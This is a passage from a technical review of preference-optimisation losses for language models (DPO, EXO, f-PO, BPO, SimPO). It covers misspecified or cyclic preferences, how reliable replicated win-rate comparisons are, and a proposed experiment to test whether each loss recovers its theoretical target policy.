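If the three pairs are equally common, the terms $0.3\,m$ add up to zero around the triangle. The remaining loss is a sum of three convex functions whose arguments must sum to zero, and it is smallest when all three margins are zero. DPO therefore predicts indifference on every pair and leaves the reference model unchanged. Its loss is 0.693 per pair, while a predictor that treated each pair separately could reach 0.611. More data or a larger network would not reduce this difference of 0.082.

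DPO therefore predicts preferences poorly here, but the policy it produces is not necessarily poor. If the reference model gives the three answers equally often, no other policy would beat DPO's policy in more than half of comparisons.

The indifference depends on annotators comparing each pair equally often. If they compare $c$ with $a$ a tenth as often as the other pairs, DPO's best margins are about 0.63 for $a$ over $b$ and for $b$ over $c$, so $a$ ranks first. If the rare comparison is instead between $a$ and $b$, $b$ ranks first. The choice of pairs then determines the result, as it did for the policy with one parameter.

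Preferences can break the triangle condition without being cyclic. If people prefer $a$ to $b$, $b$ to $c$ and $a$ to $c$, each 70% of the time, the order is consistent, but given the first two preferences, the Bradley-Terry model requires a preference of 84% for $a$ over $c$. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, DPO ranks all three pairs correctly but fits the wrong strengths, at 64%, 64% and 76%.

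Wills and colleagues measure the overall violation by $\mathcal I$, the average squared curl over three answers drawn independently from the distribution behind the data. For a sufficiently rich class of scores, the unavoidable excess loss is at most $\mathcal I/24$. It is also at least $\delta^2\mathcal I/6$ if every true and predicted preference lies between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. In the 70% cycle with equally likely answers, only two in nine draws produce three different answers, so $\mathcal I$ is 1.44. With $\delta = 0.3$, the lower bound is about 0.022 and the upper bound about 0.060. The actual excess is 0.055, averaged over all pairs, including the third in which both answers are the same.

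### What survives for pairwise decisions

A weaker guarantee needs neither the Bradley-Terry model nor a flexible policy. Call a decision correct if the policy has raised the odds of the preferred answer against the other one, compared with the reference model. Let $P$ be the share of judgements with which the policy's decisions agree, counting ties as half, and $P^*$ the highest share that any predictor could reach. If $L-L^*$ is the excess of DPO's loss over that of the best conceivable predictor, Wills and colleagues show, by a standard argument from classification theory, that

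$$P^*-P \le \sqrt{2\,(L-L^*)}.$$

This is compatible with the negative result of Mohri and Zhong because the two results measure excess loss from different baselines. On the near-synonymous pair, the best conceivable predictor has a loss of zero, so the excess is 0.693 and the bound exceeds 1. The bound still holds here, but the weak class of models makes it uninformative.

In the 70% cycle, the bound on the three pairs allows an accuracy shortfall of up to 41 percentage points. The actual shortfall is 20 points, because indifference scores 50% and the best predictor scores 70%. Any policy that ranks the answers in the order $a$, $b$, $c$ scores 56.7%, so minimising the logistic loss doesn't give the best accuracy available to a reward. In the example with a consistent order, the accuracy is as high as it can be, although the excess loss is positive.

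The guarantee leaves out much of what matters to users. A correct decision doesn't mean the preferred answer is now more likely than the other, and both answers may have become less likely. Wills and colleagues acknowledge both points and don't treat the measure as evidence of better answers.

For finite data, the bound on the excess loss is the sum of a term for the network's limited capacity, the curl term and terms for estimation error. A larger network shrinks the capacity term and may increase the estimation error, but does not change the curl term. This bound is loose too. With 60,000 pairs, scores between −1 and 1 and 95% confidence, the simplest estimation term is 0.024, which by itself allows a shortfall of 22 percentage points in accuracy.

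### Whether a separate reward model escapes

Two-stage training avoids the failure of the one-parameter policy because the reward model has its own parameters. It can learn that $a$ and $b$ are both better than $c$ even if the policy can't represent this, so the second stage optimises the policy against an accurate reward. This advantage depends on ideal conditions, namely an accurate reward model and an optimiser that finds the best policy in the family. Even then, the result is the available policy closest to the target in mode-seeking KL, the measure that Ji and colleagues defend, rather than the target itself.

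A reward model doesn't help with cycles, because it also predicts preferences from score differences. In the 70% cycle it gives all three answers the same reward, so reinforcement learning leaves the reference model unchanged. IPO doesn't help either, because every answer in this cycle has the same win rate. Mohri and Zhong point out that comparing answers directly, without scores, can handle cycles but abandons reward modelling.

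*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence on how much the first advantage matters in practice. It compares separate reward models with the implicit reward $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ of policies trained with DPO. The study used three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, trained each on one of three preference datasets, and measured how often each kind of reward ranked the preferred answer higher.

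On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the implicit reward and the separate reward model were equally good, with the separate model more accurate in 52% of the experiments. On pairs from other datasets, the separate model was more accurate in over 90% of the experiments. The implicit reward was less accurate by 3% on average and by 7% at most. The gap appeared both when the prompts came from a new source and when a different model had written the answers.

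The two kinds of model were equally accurate on pairs like those in training, which suggests that the policy's limited capacity is not the main problem there. If it were, DPO should have ranked those pairs less accurately too. The results fit better with the models extrapolating differently, though Lin and colleagues also trained them with different learning rates and numbers of epochs. Ranking accuracy is also a coarse test, because a reward can put responses in the right order without reflecting how strongly one is preferred.

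The difference affected the policies. Lin and colleagues continued training Gemma-2B on newly generated answers, using either the separate reward model or the implicit reward to select the preferred ones. After two rounds, the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 had risen from 10.1% to 13.9% with the separate model and to 11.1% with the implicit reward.

### Telling misspecification from lack of data

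An ordinary dataset, with one judgement per pair and two answers per prompt, contains no triangles, so it can't be used to measure curl. Wills and colleagues leave a practical estimator to future work. To build a suitable dataset, developers could collect 100 judgements on each of the ten pairs among five answers, for several hundred prompts. At preferences of around 70%, the sum of log-odds around a triangle would have a standard error of about 0.38. That is small enough to detect the curl of 2.54 in the cycle, but barely small enough to detect the 0.85 in the example with a consistent order. Averaging the squared sums over many prompts would help, after subtracting the 0.14 that sampling noise adds to each.

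Fitting three models to the same judgements would separate the sources of error. The first gives each pair its own probability, the second is a logistic regression with a free score for each answer, and the third is a network trained to convergence. After allowing for noise, any extra loss in the second model compared with the first comes from preferences that no reward can express. If the network's loss is higher than the second model's, the difference comes from limited capacity or incomplete optimisation. Fresh judgements on the same pairs would show how much the models had fitted noise, and judgements on new answers would test coverage.

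For a sharper test, developers could repeat some pairs more often in training while keeping the observed preference on every pair fixed. If a reward fits these preferences and the network can represent it, the converged margins won't change. If the margins change with the network but not when each response gets its own freely fitted score, the network is too limited. If they change in both cases, the preferences are inconsistent, and a larger model would not help.

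## What training experiments show about the choice of loss

A recovery guarantee describes the policy at the minimum of a loss, but most training experiments measure how often a judge, usually another language model, prefers the trained policy's answers to a fixed set of answers. This win rate depends on the loss, but also on $\beta$, the learning rate, the data and when training stops. The people who invent a loss usually run the first experiments with it, so it helps to see how much of its advantage remains when another group repeats the comparison.

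### Each loss at its own best β

The fairest early comparison is a 2024 summarisation study in which Tang and colleagues tried each loss in the GPO family at many values of $\beta$. They trained on human comparisons of summaries for 20,000 steps, with two learning rates, and tested the policy every 2,000 steps. For each test, they used a preference model with 11 billion parameters to compare the policy's summaries with those of a fixed policy.

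For every loss, the win rate first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model. The peaks were about equally high and came at a similar KL divergence, but at different values of $\beta$. The squared and truncated quadratic losses peaked at about 1, and most of the others at about 10. (For the logistic loss, Tang and colleagues also describe a value of about 1 as the best over the whole of training, so its optimum is not sharply defined.)

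They explain the difference by how strongly each loss restrains the policy. The difference is in the direction this predicts, but its size doesn't match their expansion around a margin of zero. That expansion implies that the exponential loss should do best at the same $\beta$ as the squared loss, and the logistic loss at twice that value. The tails of the curves explain the results better. At large $\beta$, the hinge loss let the policy move further than the squared loss, but not as far as the exponential, logistic and Savage losses, which never stop falling.

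In a second test, Google's PaLM-2 model compared 2,000 summaries with those of a fixed opponent. Every loss did best at a $\beta$ between 0.1 and 1, and their best results were again similar. So the best $\beta$ for a given loss can differ by a factor of ten between two evaluations of the same task. Tang and colleagues conclude that choosing $\beta$ well matters more than choosing the loss.

A comparison at one shared $\beta$ can therefore favour a loss only because that $\beta$ happens to suit it. In the first test, $\beta=1$ is the best setting for the squared loss but not for most of the others. The study shows how good a policy each loss can produce, but finding each peak required the judge's verdicts on many checkpoints. A developer without such a judge might find one loss much easier to tune than another.

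### EXO's lead over DPO

The EXO paper, also from 2024, reported much larger differences. The researchers trained Pythia-2.8B on Reddit summaries and on the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dialogues. GPT-4 then compared the model's answers to 100 prompts with the dataset's preferred answers, and the table gives the model's win rates. PPO is proximal policy optimisation, and "best of 128" means sampling 128 answers from the reference model and keeping the one the reward model scores highest.

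| Method | Reward model | Summaries | Dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | no | 30.5% | 37.0% |
| EXO, pairwise | no | 55.0% | 51.0% |
| DPO, four answers | yes | 41.0% | 49.0% |
| PPO | yes | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| EXO, four answers | yes | 64.0% | 60.0% |
| Best of 128 | yes | 60.0% | 63.0% |

On a third task, instruction following with the 6-billion-parameter ChatGLM2, EXO with a reward model led its closest competitor by 10 points in GPT-4 evaluations and by 5 in human evaluations.

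PPO got ten rounds of tuning in total across the human-preference datasets. DPO and EXO shared a learning rate, a batch size and a $\beta$ of 0.5 on the policy. The EXO paper justified that $\beta$ by varying it for the reward-model version of EXO, so DPO ran at a setting chosen to suit EXO.

One of their experiments is less open to this objection. They trained GPT-2 large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, used a sentiment classifier as the true reward, and plotted the reward of many checkpoints against their KL divergence from the reference model. EXO had a higher reward than DPO at the same divergence, so on this task its lead did not come simply from moving further from the reference model. The reward-model version of DPO also got worse when the number of answers per prompt rose from four to eight, while EXO's results began to converge. Both findings fit the argument for mode-seeking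 KL, though they come from one easy task.

EXO's lead over DPO nearly disappeared when another group ran both methods. Kim and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dialogues with pairwise EXO and with DPO, both at $\beta=0.1$. EXO won 49.5% of comparisons with the preferred answers and DPO won 48.5%. EXO's score was close to the earlier 51.0%, but DPO's was 11.5 points higher than before. The groups differed in $\beta$, optimiser, sampling temperature and choice of dialogues, so it is unclear why DPO's score rose. The rise was larger than the gap between DPO and all but one of the twelve other losses that Kim and colleagues tested.

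f-PO's lead over DPO also shrank when another group tested it. Han and colleagues reported that f-PO with the α-divergence had win rates of 61.5% on the summaries and 56.0% on the dialogues. They chose the best α after trying a range, and compared their results with the DPO and EXO figures from the earlier EXO experiments rather than retraining those models. When Kim and colleagues ran f-PO with the same α on the dialogues, its win rate was 52.0%, and its lead over DPO fell from 19 points to 3.5.

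Copying results also introduced a discrepancy. Han and colleagues give EXO with a reward model a win rate of 84.5% over the reference model on the summaries, below f-PO's 87.5%. The original figure for EXO is 88.5%, which would put it ahead of f-PO.

### Quality and diversity at a shared β

Kim and colleagues tested f-DPO, f-PO and BPO in the same dialogue set-up, training every model for one pass through the data with the same learning rate and $\beta=0.1$. GPT-4 judged the win rates, which compare each model's answers to 100 test prompts with the dataset's preferred answers. Entropy measures how unpredictable the model's answers are, estimated from five samples per prompt.

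| Framework | Version | Win rate | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | | 33.5% | 3.51 |
| DPO | | 48.5% | 2.80 |
| f-DPO | Swapped KL | 34.5% | 3.35 |
| f-DPO | α-divergence | 47.5% | 3.13 |
| f-DPO | Jensen-Shannon | 52.0% | 2.72 |
| f-DPO | χPO | 53.5% | 2.37 |
| f-PO | Mode-seeking KL (EXO) | 49.5% | 2.32 |
| f-PO | Jeffrey | 51.5% | 2.44 |
| f-PO | α-divergence | 52.0% | 2.30 |
| f-PO | Jensen-Shannon | 54.5% | 2.53 |
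| BPO | KLIEP | 48.5% | 2.90 |
| BPO | LSIF | 50.5% | 2.91 |
| BPO | Basu's power | 51.0% | 2.80 |
| BPO | SBA | 57.0% | 3.01 |

Within f-DPO, win rates rise as entropy falls. The f-PO losses all win slightly more often than DPO but give less varied answers. Kim and colleagues call this a trade-off between fidelity and diversity, and point out that the BPO losses avoid it. SBA, their own version, beat DPO on both measures. Its answers also had a higher share of distinct words, and its sampled answers overlapped less.

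The shared $\beta$ alone could produce the pattern for f-DPO and f-PO. To fit an 80% preference at $\beta=0.1$, DPO needs the log-ratios of the two answers to differ by 13.9. With the swapped KL penalty, f-DPO can fit it by lowering the rejected answer's log-ratio by 2.7 and leaving the preferred answer's unchanged. The policy can therefore stay much closer to the reference model, and its win rate and entropy are close to that model's. Pairwise EXO lets the policy move further from the reference model than DPO does at the same $\beta$, and its entropy is among the lowest in the table.

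Testing whether the shape of a penalty gives a better trade-off would require varying $\beta$ for each loss and comparing the curves, as in the GPO study. DPO presumably has a curve too, since a larger $\beta$ would keep it closer to the reference model. With only one point per loss, it is impossible to tell whether another loss lies above DPO's curve or just further along it.

### What differences between BPO losses mean

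This explanation doesn't work for SBA, because every BPO loss has the same minimiser as DPO at the same $\beta$. If all these runs had reached that minimiser, DPO and the four BPO losses would have equal win rates and entropies, apart from noise, so any real difference means that at least one run did not reach it. SBA's lead is therefore no evidence that the recovery guarantee helps. If the lead is real, it comes from the path that training took.

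Kim and colleagues also varied the shape parameter λ, both for Basu's power divergence and for SBA, its scaled version:

| λ | SBA | Basu's power |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 48.0% | 49.0% |
| 0 | 53.5% | 48.5% |
| 0.5 | 52.5% | 50.5% |
| 1 | 56.5% | 50.5% |
| 1.2 | 57.0% | failed |
| 1.5 | 53.5% | failed |
| 2 | 47.0% | failed |
| 3 | 46.0% | failed |

The SBA results rise and fall fairly smoothly, which suggests a real effect, but the best score is only about five points above the average. With 100 prompts, the standard error is about five points, so if eight losses were equally good and their errors independent, the best would be expected to score about seven points above the average by chance alone.

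The differences between the two columns are more worrying, because for a given λ the losses differ only by a constant factor, which the optimiser should have largely cancelled. At λ = 0 and λ = 1 the win rates differ by 5 and 6 points, which are larger gaps than those between DPO and most of the other losses in the study. Whether noise or step size caused this, a similar gap between two different losses is weak evidence about their shapes.

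Another experiment combined two f-DPO penalties with five curves, the logistic one and SBA at four values of λ. Win rates ranged from 31.5% to 39.5% with the swapped KL penalty, and from 48.5% to 55.0% with Jensen-Shannon. The penalty made far more difference than the curve at a shared $\beta$. λ = 1 gave the lowest win rate with both penalties, although it was close to the best with DPO's ordinary margin. These results don't support any one λ as a good default.

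BPO's largest lead in these direct comparisons was on Reddit summaries, with the older model GPT-J and $\beta=0.5$. BPO won 61.0% of comparisons with the preferred summaries, f-PO 52.5%, DPO 47.0% and f-DPO 46.0%. BPO also led at every sampling temperature. However, the tuning was uneven. Kim and colleagues used the versions of f-DPO and f-PO that had done best on dialogues, but changed λ for SBA from 1.2 to −0.5, a value with which it had done no better than DPO on dialogues. The f-DPO version was χPO, which had beaten DPO on dialogues but fell slightly behind it on summaries. The gap might have been smaller if they had also chosen a new penalty for f-DPO and a new divergence for f-PO.

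### The AlpacaEval scores of 45.3% and 55.9%

The most prominent results for f-PO and BPO are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 prompts. GPT-4 Turbo writes the opposing answers and also judges. Both groups started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Han and colleagues report 45.3% for f-PO, and Kim and colleagues report 55.9% for BPO, the highest figure they knew of for a model of this type in 2025. Each score belongs beside the baselines in its own table:

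| Method | Table with f-PO | Table with BPO |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 26.0% | 26.0% |
| IPO | 35.6% | 46.8% |
| DPO | 40.3% | 48.2% |
| SimPO | 44.7% | 53.7% |
| The new method | 45.3% | 55.9% |

The baselines differ because the training data came from two versions of the preference dataset, an older and a newer one. Both groups took their baselines from SimPO's developers, who had published results for both versions. As Kim and colleagues note, f-PO used the older version, while BPO and the baselines in the right-hand column used the newer one.

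SimPO gained 9.0 points between the two versions and DPO gained 7.9. Of the 10.6 points between f-PO and BPO, 9.0 therefore match SimPO's gain with its loss unchanged. The other 1.6 come from their different leads over SimPO, which were 0.6 points for f-PO and 2.2 for BPO. In these tables, moving DPO to the newer data raised the score more than replacing DPO with SimPO, f-PO or BPO did on either version.

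Even these small leads are uncertain. f-PO's score is the best from a range of α values, and on Arena-Hard it scored slightly below SimPO, 33.5% to 33.8%. BPO scored 38.0% on Arena-Hard, but its 95% interval (35.5% to 39.7%) includes SimPO's 36.5%. BPO's clearest gain was in win rate without the length adjustment, 51.5% against 47.5%, with a standard error of about 1.5 points.

Neither score tests whether a loss recovers the KL target, because both methods used SimPO's length-averaged log-probabilities here.

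The frameworks can be compared more closely on Mistral-7B, because the two tables list the same scores for the reference model (8.4%) and DPO (15.1%). The SimPO-based versions of f-PO and BPO both scored 23.7%, about two points above SimPO. So the ten-point gap between the frameworks disappears when the baselines match.

Kim and colleagues also put SBA into Zephyr, an openly published recipe that trains Mistral-7B with DPO. With the ordinary margin, SBA scored 19.1%, compared with 15.1% for DPO. This is the best benchmark evidence for a loss that, apart from its clipping of extreme ratios, has the guarantee. Standard errors on this benchmark were about one point, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. But the DPO score came from earlier work, and the two runs may have used different learning rates.

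None of the trained models with a stated size exceeds 8 billion parameters, so these experiments can't show how the losses compare in much larger models.

### Why a win rate cannot show recovery

Suppose a prompt has two answers, equally likely under the reference model, and people prefer $a$ to $b$ 80% of the time. At $\beta=1$ the KL target gives $a$ with probability 0.8. If a policy gives $a$ with probability $q$, and ties count as half, its expected win rate against the reference model is

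$$0.65\,q + 0.35\,(1-q).$$

The target policy wins 59% of the time, while a policy that always answers $a$ wins 65%. The win rate keeps rising with $q$ past the target, so a loss that overshoots the target can produce a higher win rate than one that recovers it exactly. The target trades some wins for staying close to the reference model, and the win rate doesn't measure that closeness.

The judge's preferences may also differ from those in the training data, so even a policy that matched the annotators' preferences perfectly could do poorly. In the EXO experiments, the best-of-128 method won 98.2% of dialogue comparisons against the preferred answers when the reward model judged, and 63.0% when GPT-4 did.

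Win rates are still useful in practice. If each loss has its own well-chosen $\beta$ and learning rate, and the evaluation uses enough prompts, a higher win rate means that a loss trains a policy whose answers the judge prefers, which is what many developers want. But the win rates of EXPO, SquaredPO, χPO and AuxDPO, like those of f-PO and BPO, don't measure how close the trained policy came to the one in the proof.

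### A direct test of recovery

EXO's designers made a limited attempt to measure that distance, using one film-review prompt. They drew 256 continuations from the reference model and compared the trained policies' probabilities with the target's, which they could estimate because they knew the reward. EXO was closer to the target on the most likely continuations, and DPO gave too much probability to unlikely ones. One prompt is too few to establish a pattern, especially since the exact minimum of pairwise EXO usually isn't the target. The EXPO experiments measured distances more fully, but on a table of three answers instead of a language model.

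A proper test could use a small language model and a few hundred prompts. The experimenter would sample eight answers to each prompt from the reference model, giving 28 pairs per prompt, and score every answer with a fixed function that returns a reward between 0 and 3. The Bradley-Terry model then puts every preference probability $p$ between about 5% and 95%. A program could draw 100 labels for each pair with probability $p$, or avoid the noise from sampling labels by including each pair in both orders with weights $p$ and $1-p$.

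Next, the experimenter would train a copy of the model with each loss at $\beta=1$, choosing the learning rate separately for each and continuing until the loss stopped falling. For DPO and all the BPO losses, every margin on the compared answers should equal the known difference in reward. The squared loss and pairwise EXO should settle at other margins, which the experimenter can calculate in advance, so including them would confirm that the test can distinguish a right minimum from a wrong one.

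The fixed scoring function also makes it possible to measure the distance over all answers, including those outside the dataset:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - r/\beta\big] + \log Z(x).$$

Samples from the trained policy give the first term. The sum $Z(x)$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over answers from the reference model. With rewards up to 3 and $\beta=1$, each value is at most about 20, so 10,000 samples estimate $\log Z(x)$ with a standard error of at most about 0.02. At $\beta=0.1$ the values could reach $e^{30}$ and the estimate would be too noisy to use, so the test has to use a larger $\beta$ than many developers do.

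If the margins on the compared pairs are right but this KL divergence is large, the loss has fitted the comparisons and the data have left the other answers undetermined. If the margins are still wrong when the loss has stopped falling, the network or the optimiser is the cause. The experimenter should also measure both distances after an ordinary run, with one label per pair and a single pass through the data. If DPO and SBA are both far from the target after that run, and move towards the same policy only with much longer training, SBA's advantage comes from how it trains, and the shared guarantee has little to do with the policies developers use.
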